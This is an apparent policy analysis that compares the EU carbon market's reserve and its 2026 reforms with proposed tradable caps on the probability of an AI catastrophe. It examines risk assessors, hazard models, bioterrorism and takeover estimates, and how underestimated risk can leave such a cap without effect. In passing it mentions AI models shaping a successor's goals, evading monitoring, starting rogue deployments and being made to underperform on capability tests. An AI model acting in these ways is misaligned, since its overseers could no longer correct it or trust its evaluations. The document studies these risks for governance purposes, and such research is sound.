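A simpler correction would be a minimum price at auctions. If the floor is 20 euros and nobody bids that much, the government keeps the allowances, and supply shrinks until the price recovers. California and a group of north-eastern US states have used such floors for years. A floor takes effect at the next auction after a surplus lowers the price, whatever caused the surplus. Companies that bank allowances because they fear a shortage would not trigger it, since their purchases push the price up. Neuhoff and colleagues recommended a floor in 2006. They calculated that it would cover the range of uncertainty in their projections if every government auctioned the 10 percent of allowances that the second-period rules permitted, about 200 million a year. But a floor cannot help when free allowances alone exceed emissions, and someone has to choose the price. In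 the EU, opponents can also argue that a minimum price amounts to a tax, and Egenhofer and colleagues note that tax measures require the agreement of every member state. The Commission's 1992 carbon tax proposal failed because of this requirement. A reserve avoids the objection because it adjusts the quantity of allowances and sets no price.

### The 2026 change to invalidation

By 2026 the political worry had shifted from too many allowances to too few. On 1 April, the European Commission's *EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market* (2026) announced a proposal to stop invalidating allowances altogether and keep the withheld ones as a buffer. The main argument is about the next decade, as the cap keeps falling. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, a larger reserve could help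 to manage a tight market after the mid-2030s. With very few new allowances on sale, a cold winter or a failed investment could cause a price spike, and a reserve of 400 million allowances might not be enough to calm it.

The Commission also presented the proposal as a short-term response to high and volatile energy prices, but this argument is weaker. Allowances in the reserve do not reach the market until circulation falls below 400 million or the price rises steeply enough to trigger a release. Ending invalidation therefore does not add allowances to the next auctions. It can lower today's price only if traders expect the extra allowances to eventually reach the market.

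That expectation is also the main reason to keep invalidation. Unless allowances in the reserve are invalidated, they may later be used to cover emissions. If governments withheld 276 million allowances a year, four years without invalidation would add about 1.1 billion to the reserve, roughly a year's emissions. Future politicians under pressure from industry could find it hard not to release them.

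The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026) reports that member states agreed on their negotiating position in September and reached a provisional deal with Parliament on 20 October. The deal is a compromise that keeps invalidation but raises the limit from 400 to 700 million allowances. Irish climate minister Darragh O'Brien said it would give industry "immediate flexibility" while protecting the integrity of the market. The increase saves at most 300 million allowances, and only once. In the earlier example, the reserve would rise to 676 million in the first year and lose nothing. Another intake of the same size would bring it to 952 million, and 252 million allowances would become invalid. The negotiators also agreed that a wider review of the scheme should consider gradually lowering the limit again.

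That review is controversial. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) describes July plans to let companies keep free allowances for longer and use international credits again from 2036. Environmental groups have warned that these concessions could undermine the EU's 2040 climate target, according to Euronews' *EU's 2040 climate target at risk* (2026). The concern about credits has a precedent, since imported credits were equivalent to about half of the surplus that led the EU to create the reserve.

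Parliament approved the new limit on 24 November 2026 by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions. Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve* shows that the centre-right, social democratic, liberal and green groups supplied 366 of the votes in favour, and that the far-right Patriots for Europe cast 53 votes against. The Council, which represents the member states, had promised in October to endorse Parliament's text but still had to adopt it formally after the vote. The decision takes effect on the third day after its publication in the EU's Official Journal, and the limit remains 400 million until then.

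## Proposals to cap the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the estimates they need

A cap on the probability of an AI catastrophe would have no verified record to work from, unlike the Market Stability Reserve. The closest published proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and suggests policies for it. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes several ways the US government could slow the development of the most capable AI systems. The government could order a temporary pause, reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, or forbid companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. An auditor could check each of these fairly directly. The group would prefer to limit the risk itself, although it expects this to take more preparation and to be difficult to run well.

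### A monthly limit for each company

The government would appoint several outside risk assessors and give them the same access to a company's systems as an employee has. Each assessor would estimate the probability that the company's operations cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, in a specific future period. The company would have to keep a weighted average of these estimates below a limit, with the same weights used for every company. The group's example is 1 percent a month. Assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because even one catastrophe would be irreversible, so nobody could learn from it.

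The 1 percent comes from a worked example covering the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The limit lowers that chance to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China, or roughly 1 percent per company per month for three companies.

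Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99 to the power of 54, or 58 percent, leaving a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. But if the limit slows development and stretches the period to 30 months, there are 90 company-months and the permitted risk rises to about 60 percent. Unlike the EU's cap, which fixed total emissions for the whole period, a monthly limit fixes only a rate, so the total risk depends on how long the dangerous period lasts.

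The AI Futures Project calls its own example enormously high. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The project also warns that even 1 percent might be extremely hard to achieve, because AI capabilities would be changing so fast.

The case for limiting risk directly is that it rewards whatever makes a company safer. Suppose a company finds that one of its models has been trying to shape its successor's goals. A risk limit would give the company a reason to withdraw the model, whereas a limit on computing power would only slow the company down. A risk limit would also give companies a reason to agree on a safer algorithm that needs ten times as much computing power.

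Most of the group's doubts are about the assessors. A cap would need competent ones, and companies will press them to conclude that their AI is safe. A hostile government could also use an unfavourable assessment to punish a company it dislikes, and nobody could prove the assessment was biased. The event whose probability is capped is also hard to define. A threshold such as a billion deaths is clear, but a government might have lost the power to intervene long before then. An earlier threshold, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off their company's data centre, is more useful but vaguer. The group adds that a limit on near-term risk gives companies little reason to pay for long-term safety research.

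### What trading would add

The proposal limits each company separately and does not include trading. A company whose risk assessors estimate at 0.4 percent gains nothing from being so far under the limit, while one at 1.3 percent must reduce its risk whatever the cost. To make the limit tradable, the regulator could issue 30,000 risk permits a month for the three companies together, each covering a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. If every company received 10,000, the first would need only 4,000 and could sell spare permits to the second, which would need 13,000.

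Trading a fixed number of permits would also keep the total permitted risk constant when a new company enters. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, a fourth company would add 1 percent a month to that total. With trading, it would have to buy permits from the other three.

A permit market needs risk estimates that are comparable between companies. A tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from the Drax power station or a Polish heat plant. By contrast, an AI risk permit covers the same probability at two companies only if their charged risks are equally accurate. Charged risk is the probability that assessors assign when a developer must surrender permits. If assessors underestimate one company's risk, that company can sell permits it needs to cover its actual risk, and the buyer can use them to take additional risk.

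### Whether a limit on risk fits a limit on delay

A government will accept slower AI development only while its rivals stay behind. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model of one AI developer to ask whether a regulator can promise both a maximum monthly risk and a maximum delay.

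The model measures danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. If these rates add up to *H* over a period, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−*H*). A probability of 75 percent therefore corresponds to a total of about 1.39. The hazard at any moment is

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger per step forward × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge)

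Going slower without safety research increases the risk, because the company takes the same steps, each with the same danger, but runs dangerous models for more months. Delay helps only if researchers use the extra time to learn how to make later models safer.

Gan works this out for the AI Futures Project's example. The limit is a hazard of 4.9 percent a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a catastrophe after about eleven days on average. That is 57 times the combined limit, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months. Development can last up to 30 months (18 at full speed plus a year's delay), so there is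 enough time. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 30), no rule can keep both promises.

Even 57 percent is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for developing the final model. A policy that Gan shows to be workable needs 69 percent productivity. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then repeats its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. The policy works less well if lessons from early models do not carry over to later ones. If half the knowledge is lost, research must be more productive than the model assumes.

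Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe, so Gan infers this from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan treats the regime that lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent as a 12-month pause and calculates that research at its usual scale must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month. The 57 and 69 percent are relative to that figure, so any error in the original judgments also affects them.

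Gan makes clear that these figures are not estimates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) repeats the example and the warning, and adds a milder scenario in which the limit reduces the risk from 25 to 10 percent. The 40 percent figure appears in all three works, but it is a single judgment made for the sake of an example.

### From a capability test to a probability

The assessors would need a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Engineers estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened by breaking them into steps. The nuclear industry uses both fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which trace a single failure forward to its possible outcomes.

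Suppose an AI model causes a catastrophe only if it pursues a harmful goal, its developer's monitoring misses this, and outsiders then fail to stop it. If assessors put these probabilities at 2, 10 and 5 percent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05, or one in 10,000, and the developer would surrender 100 permits. But if each probability is really three times as high, the risk is 27 times as high. The probabilities also depend on one another, because a model that can evade its developer's monitoring is probably harder for everyone else to stop.

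Engineers have data on how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail, and they know how the parts fit together. For AI, both the structure of the scenarios and the main probabilities are contested, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that risk modelling is still less mature for the most advanced AI than in other safety-critical industries.

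A fault tree also leaves out accidents that nobody has imagined. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues suggest that one team keep writing detailed disaster scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate their likelihood and cost. They take the idea from American terrorism insurance, where in 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026), Carpenter calls on the government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Writing scenarios can reduce the number of unimagined disasters, but nobody can know how many remain.

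Most of the numbers have to come from experts. Developers already test what their models can do, so one approach is to ask experts how much a given test result would change the risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They first estimated the damage without AI from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the harm per attack. For one kind of attack, nine security experts then estimated how these factors would change if a model could solve tasks of a certain difficulty, discussed their disagreements and revised their answers. For the other eight kinds, AI models simulating experts supplied the estimates. A Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values from the estimated ranges many times, then gave a range for the total damage. The experts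 disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement grew for harder tasks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

### A worked estimate

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research organisation GovAI, gives the clearest example of a probability built this way. The estimate covers one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic.

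Righetti starts with three groups: about 150,000 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others. The model estimates the share of each group who could make a virus, subtracts those whom existing safeguards would stop, and multiplies by the tiny fraction who would try in a given year. It then applies a 20 percent chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths if it does. The evidence includes past attacks, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

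Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. It enables an additional 10 percent of the science graduates in a controlled trial to make an influenza virus, and an expert panel judges that the attack plans it helps write are satisfactory.

| | Before | After AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists able to make a virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science graduates able to | 1% | 11% |
| Others able to | 0.1% | 1% |
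| Total after subtracting those stopped | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90 percent range for that chance | 0.02–1.4% | 0.15–13% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

(The central figures don't multiply out exactly, presumably because they come from simulations over wide ranges.)

Six experts and five superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own figures. Their median estimate of the annual chance rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, with a range of 0.1 to 3.3 percent for the second figure. These estimates are reassuringly close to Righetti's, but less independent than they look, because the reviewers filled in Righetti's model rather than building their own.

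The upper end of Righetti's range after the tests is more than 80 times the lower end. If each permit covered a one-in-a-million risk, the yearly risk would require between 1,500 and 130,000 permits. This range applies to one narrow scenario without further safeguards. An assessor would need similar models for other kinds of attack, hostile states and AI that acts on its own.

The estimate is also for a world in which AI has a certain capability, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of a single model. Suppose three companies each release a model that passes the tests. If any one of them withdrew its model, attackers could use the other two, so each company could argue that its own model adds almost nothing, even though the three together have added 0.85 percentage points a year. Before charging anyone, the regulator would have to decide whether to compare each model with a world that has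 no such AI or with one that already has its competitors. The European scheme also had a baseline problem, but better data alone cannot solve this one.

### Forecasting panels

Assessors can ask a panel for the overall probability instead of modelling each step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. The median expert put the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

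Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. The panel's forecast of AI capabilities was thus wrong by at least five years. Researchers could show this by running a test, but no comparable test exists for the 1.5 percent estimate.

The median expert the institute asked put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The risk charged to a model would therefore depend heavily on precautions that its developer does not control.

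### How far the estimates differ

Estimates of the total risk from AI vary even more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of AI systems with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Other studies cover much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk and counted any harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic.

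| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Irreversible AI takeover | 18 months at full speed | 75% |
| Samotsvety Forecasting, cited by Gan | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100 | 25% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | Existential catastrophe from AI | No end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 272 experts | A million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | At least 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk |
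| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% with a certain AI capability |
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | One year | 0.15%, or 1.0% with certain AI capabilities |

These rows measure different things, so ranking them would be a mistake. A loss of 100 billion dollars is far less severe than human extinction, which helps explain how experts can see a 10 percent chance of such a loss from many separate causes within five years.

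The period matters just as much. Samotsvety's 2022 forecast was 25 percent by 2100, which is about 0.03 percent a month if spread evenly over the 78 years. If the same danger fell entirely within an 18-month burst of progress, it would be about 1.6 percent a month. The same total can therefore imply monthly figures about fifty times apart, depending on when the danger comes.

When estimates differ this much, their average can depend heavily on who gives them. Among the AI researchers, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. The AI Futures Project would use a weighted average of its assessors' estimates, so the appointment of one or two assessors could decide whether a company is within the limit.

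AI systems' estimates vary much less than people's, with the middle 90 percent falling between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Murray and colleagues likewise found that simulated experts were less uncertain than human ones. But AI systems learned from much the same text, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right and a weak reason to use them as assessors.

### Risk reports without probabilities

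Companies and outside assessors have started to publish regular risk reports, but the main ones from 2026 don't express their conclusions as probabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers the company's activities as a whole, including models it uses only internally. It rates the risk of sabotage by AI models as "very low but not negligible", and the risk of AI helping to create new biological or chemical weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

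Anthropic's second report, in August, comes closer to a calculation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how it divides the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic does not turn this into an overall probability. Its arguments pointed to a very low risk, but it rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain. The rating therefore combines the size of the risk with confidence in the estimate, and a permit system would have to separate the two. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms.

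The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding that its automated safeguards had a gap for eleven months. A regulator that had already collected permits for those months would have collected too few.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is the nearest equivalent to the assessors in the AI Futures Project's proposal. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such a deployment very hard to stop. The AI Futures Project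 points out that METR gives no quantitative estimates, which the project's proposal would require.

METR also acknowledges that its independence is limited. It depends on good relations with the companies, any of which could leave the exercise without the public knowing. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither firmly defensible nor important to its conclusions. European verifiers also worked for the operators they checked, but they had much less room for judgment when checking a fuel invoice.

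A cap needs numerical estimates, because nobody can subtract "very low" from it. A developer would need 1,000 permits if "very low" meant one in a thousand, but only one if it meant one in a million. Numbers also help experts find out where they disagree, which is why Murray and colleagues published theirs despite their doubts. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. There is still a reasonable case for using words, since a figure such as 0.3 percent can suggest knowledge that nobody has, and others may treat a company's published estimate as a measurement.

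Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the discussion of outside auditors has advanced further than the science. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a good score on a safety test may only show that training taught the model to pass it. She thinks it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

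## How wrong risk estimates can leave a cap without effect

A regulator that issued risk permits would need two kinds of estimate. To decide how many permits to issue, it would need a baseline, which is an estimate of the risk that companies would impose without the scheme. Later, assessors would have to estimate the risk from each model, called its charged risk, to decide how many permits its developer must surrender. People might call a mistaken estimate of either kind "generous", meaning that the baseline is too high or the charged risk is too low.

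The European scheme had trouble mainly with the baseline. Governments issued too many allowances because they relied on unverified figures, but a power station that emitted a million tonnes still had to surrender a million allowances, since a verifier had checked its fuel records. The number of permits an AI developer had to surrender would also depend on an estimate, in this case of risk. The analysis below does not come from a published proposal, and its permit numbers are invented.

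### When the cap binds

Call the true risk without the scheme *R*, measured in permits. The regulator's baseline is *b* × *R*, so *b* = 1.3 means an estimate that is 30 percent too high. If the regulator wants to cut risk by a share *c*, it issues

permits issued = (1 − *c*) × *b* × *R*

Assessors then charge companies for a share *m* of the true risk. Companies that carry on as before need *m* × *R* permits, and they have to change something only if that is more than the regulator issued. *R* appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves a short condition:

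the cap binds only if *m* > (1 − *c*) × *b*

Suppose *R* is 300 permits, each covering a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and the regulator wants to cut this by 20 percent, to 240.

| | *b* | *m* | Permits issued | Permits needed if nothing changes | True risk under the cap | Official risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates correct | 1 | 1 | 240 | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Baseline too high | 1.3 | 1 | 312 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
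| Charge too low | 1 | 0.5 | 240 | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| Both too low | 0.5 | 0.5 | 120 | 150 | 240 | 120 |
| Charge slightly too low | 1 | 0.9 | 240 | 270 | 267 | 240 |

The case with the high baseline repeats what happened in the European trial period. The regulator issues 312 permits but companies need only 300, so the cap has no effect and the 12 spare permits push the price towards zero. But the official risk figure is correct, so the regulator can see that it issued too many permits and issue fewer next time.

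Charging companies for only half their true risk does more damage. The regulator issues the right number of permits, 240, but companies need only 150 and again change nothing. True risk stays at 300, 25 percent above the intended 240. Because the official figure is 150, the regulator appears to have kept risk well below its target.

If both estimates are half the true value, the errors cancel out for the companies. They have 120 permits, need 150, and must cut their risk by a fifth, as the regulator intended. But after the cut, the true risk is 240, while the government believes it is 120. This matters for any decision that depends on the level of risk, such as whether to allow the technology or how much to spend on emergency planning.

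The last row shows that a cap can bind and still lose much of its effect. With a charge 10 percent too low, true risk falls to 267, a cut of 11 percent instead of 20. In general, when the cap binds, companies can impose *b* ÷ *m* times as much risk as the regulator intended.

A cap that aims for a small cut leaves little room for underestimating risk. If the baseline is correct, a cap that aims for a 20 percent cut stops binding once assessors estimate the risk at 80 percent of its true level or less. For a 5 percent cut, the threshold is 95 percent. Europe's first carbon cap aimed for a cut of less than 5 percent, so ordinary changes in weather and economic growth could have stopped it from binding. Estimates of AI risk are much less certain than forecasts of emissions. The top of Righetti's range for one narrow kind of attack was more than 80 times the bottom. To keep binding when assessors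 estimate the risk at a third of its true level, a cap would have to aim for a cut of more than two thirds. If they estimate it at a tenth, the cut would have to be more than 90 percent.

The share *m* is an average across companies, weighted by their true risk, so a mistake about one large company can be enough to leave the cap without effect. Suppose three companies each impose a risk that should require 100 permits, but assessors require only 40 from one of them. The companies then need 240 permits in total, exactly the number issued, so none of them has to reduce its risk. By contrast, the European scheme covered more than 11,000 installations, so a mistake about a single cement kiln hardly mattered.

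Unequal charges also undermine the case for trading, which is that it leads companies to cut risk where doing so is cheapest. If a permit costs 1,000 euros, a company whose risk is assessed accurately saves 1,000 euros for each permit's worth of risk it removes. A company charged for only 40 percent of its risk saves 400 euros, so it will skip safety measures that cost 500 euros per permit's worth of risk, while accurately assessed companies pay for measures that cost 900.

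### High at allocation, low at surrender

If companies receive free permits in proportion to their baseline risk, each gains from a high risk estimate when the regulator sets the baseline and a low one when assessors calculate how many permits it owes. European factories likewise gained from overstating their baseline emissions and understating their later ones, but verification made the later emissions hard to understate.

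An AI developer could argue that without the scheme it would have released its model with few safeguards, and later that its safeguards have made the model nearly harmless. The two claims are consistent, and either might be true. Together they imply a large reduction in risk, whether or not that reduction happened.

The formula for the European surplus had two parts, over-allocation and abatement. With an uncertain charge there are three:

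permits issued − charged risk = (permits issued − *R*) + (*R* − true risk) + (true risk − charged risk)

The first bracket is over-allocation, the second is the real reduction in risk, and the third is the risk that assessors failed to charge. In the example with a charge of one half, 90 permits are left over. The first bracket is −60 because the regulator issued 60 fewer permits than *R*, the second is 0 because the companies did nothing, and the third is 150 because the assessors missed half the risk. If the companies had instead halved their risk and the assessors had charged them correctly, the brackets would be −60, 150 and 0, and 90 permits would still be left over. The registry would therefore show the same surplus whether the companies had done nothing or had cut their risk by much more than the regulator asked.

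AI developers probably have less incentive to exaggerate a baseline than European factories did. A cement works lost nothing by reporting high CO2 emissions for 2001, but a company that calls its own models dangerous may attract lawsuits, worried customers and stricter rules. A low risk estimate saves the company money when it surrenders permits and is also good publicity, so companies are more likely to surrender too few permits than to exaggerate their baselines.

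Bank regulation is a well-documented case. Since 2007, an international standard called Basel II has allowed banks to use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. These estimates help determine how much capital (shareholder funding that can absorb losses) a bank must hold. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how this worked in Germany, where supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time. Two banks could therefore lend to the same firm and both estimate its probability of default, while the estimate affected the capital requirement of only one of them.

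For the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they affected the capital requirement. The researchers also compared the estimates with later defaults. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed 34.7 billion euros more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent. Their requirements were therefore about 57 percent of what actual default rates would have required. If firms in a permit scheme similarly needed permits for only 57 percent of their actual risk, a cap that aimed to cut risk by less than 43 percent from a correct baseline would have no effect.

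The banks seem to have known that the loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on them. The understatement was larger at banks that were short of capital and so had more to gain from it. But Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the estimate for an existing borrower when its loan moved to the new rules. The understatement grew with new lending. In 2009, estimates fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

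An AI developer might not have to falsify anything either. Its permit bill depends on *m* × true risk, so it can lower the bill by making its models safer or by choosing designs and safeguards that score well under the assessors' methods. The AI Futures Project anticipates a cruder tactic: companies could deliberately make their models underperform on capability tests, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this.

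Assessors can also charge too little even when everyone is honest. If a rival steals a company's model or trains its own model on the outputs, the danger comes from the rival. The AI Futures Project warns that such effects are hard to include in assessments of near-term risk. A charge that covers only what happens inside the company would omit them.

### Testing a limit of 1 percent a month

The AI Futures Project's example limit, a 1 percent risk per month for each company, does not require the regulator to divide a baseline among companies. But the 1 percent came from an example in which development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. If the true chance is lower, the limit may not constrain companies, for the same reason that a high baseline loosens a cap.

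Probabilities this large can't be added. A commenter on *Risk Contracts*, an online post proposing tradable permits for existential risk, modeled on CO2 allowances, illustrates this with Russian roulette. If each pull of the trigger carries a one-in-six chance of death, the chances for seven pulls add up to more than 100 percent, but the actual chance of dying is 72 percent. The error is negligible in the 300-permit example, where the total risk is 0.03 percent. For the monthly limit, one has to multiply the chances of survival instead.

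Over 18 months, the limit permits three companies a total risk of about 42 percent. **On average, the limit binds only if the total risk at full speed is higher than 42 percent.** If that risk is 75 percent, each company averages 2.5 percent a month and the limit requires a large cut. If it is 25 percent, the average is about 0.5 percent a month, and if it is 10 percent, about 0.2 percent. In either case, companies could continue at full speed and stay well below the limit on average.

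Even the 75 percent case depends on the charge. If the assessors detected only 39 percent of the danger, they would estimate the average company's risk at exactly 1 percent a month, so the limit would require no cut on average.

The average can be misleading, however, because the risk may be concentrated at the end. Gan assumes that progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research, and that three quarters of the full-speed risk falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. Gan also tests lower total risks, but tightens the limit in proportion each time. The limit is about 0.12 percent a month per company for a full-speed risk of 10 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for a full-speed risk of 75 percent. Gan notes that an unchanged limit would be much looser but does not study that case.

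The table below does so for the 1 percent limit. It scales down Gan's curve for the danger at full speed and divides the risk equally among the three companies.

| Risk over 18 months at full speed | Average per company per month | Risk per company in the final month | Months above the 1 percent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.5% | 20% | last seven |
| 25% | 0.5% | 4.5% | last two |
| 10% | 0.2% | 1.7% | the last |
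| 5% | 0.1% | 0.8% | none |

A limit that is loose on average can therefore still bind in the final months, when slowing down would help most, even if the total risk is only 10 percent. But an underestimate could easily remove this protection. If the total risk were 10 percent and assessors missed 40 percent of the risk in the final month, they would put that month's risk at about 1 percent and let the company continue. They would be making this estimate while the models were changing faster than ever.

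The late effect also disappears if companies can save unused permits from the early months, because in the 10 percent case the limit allows about five times as much risk over the whole period as the companies impose. A somewhat higher maximum would remove the effect too. At 2 percent, the limit would no longer bind in any month of the 10 percent case. The AI Futures Project expects to set a higher maximum, since 1 percent is the average in its example and the early months may carry less risk than the later ones.

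A regulator also has to choose which estimate to use. The 25 percent comes from Samotsvety's forecast, and the 5 and 10 percent come from surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, but none refers to the same 18 months. Surveys of separate dangers are also hard to combine into one baseline. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years for each of 18 risks. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 percent. But the categories overlap, so a cyberattack by a highly capable AI system could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous AI capabilities". A regulator who treated the categories as separate would count the same disasters more than once and set the baseline too high.

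### What verified emissions made possible

European governments set their caps with poor data, but the mistake became clear soon afterwards, in a single week in April 2006. A similar mistake in a cap on AI risk would not come to light so quickly, because the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low.

Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that each of three companies carries a risk of 1 percent a month or only 0.1 percent. After a year without a catastrophe, the probability it gives the higher figure would fall only from 50 to 42 percent. That probability would take nearly seven years without a catastrophe to reach 10 percent, and the AI Futures Project's example covers only 18 months. So assessors could count only a tenth of the true risk throughout that period, and the regulator probably couldn't tell from the record.

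The regulator could also test whether monitoring catches a model that misbehaves on purpose, count small incidents, and look for safeguards that failed. This evidence can show that an estimate was too low, but it can't confirm that an estimate was right, because it covers only some of the steps that lead to a catastrophe, and the remaining steps may never have happened.

Other fields with hard-to-measure risks still get some feedback. *Tradeable risk permits to prevent future introductions of invasive alien species* (Horan and Lupi, 2005) considers permits for ships that may carry foreign species into North America's Great Lakes in their ballast water. Few ships release an invader, and nobody can reliably observe which ones do, so a regulator would have to charge every ship for an estimated probability. Regulators of AI models face a similar problem. But biologists eventually find new species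 in the lakes, and they attribute more than 60 percent of the introductions since 1960 to commercial shipping. If the permits implied one invasion in 20 years and five occurred, the regulator would know that the charges were too low and could raise them. Bank supervisors get the same kind of check from defaults, and much faster.

Capping something measurable would reduce the dependence on judgment. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes tradable permits for the computing power used in high-stakes training runs. Data centres already meter this computing power and bill for it, so auditors could check it much as they check fuel use. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer, so that those with better safeguards would need fewer permits.

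The multiplier makes the number of permits depend on a risk estimate again. If it can range from 0.5 to 2, a run that uses 100 units of computing power needs between 50 and 200 permits, depending on the evaluators' opinion. An evaluator can therefore reduce the number of permits by at most a factor of four, but that number is also less closely tied to danger. As Christoph concedes, computing power is not harm, and one run may be thousands of times as dangerous as another of the same size. Christoph also points to bank capital rules as evidence that imperfect pricing is better than none. That may be right, but the German banks show how imperfect the pricing can become.

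### What a price of zero would mean

By early 2007, the European carbon price was near zero mainly because companies had more allowances than they needed and could not save them. Economists still argued about how much of the surplus came from real cuts, but nobody doubted the emissions figures. In a risk market, a price of zero could mean that AI companies had become very safe, that the regulator had issued too many permits, or that the assessors were missing most of the danger. Only the last would be an emergency, but the regulator could not tell from the price which explanation was correct.

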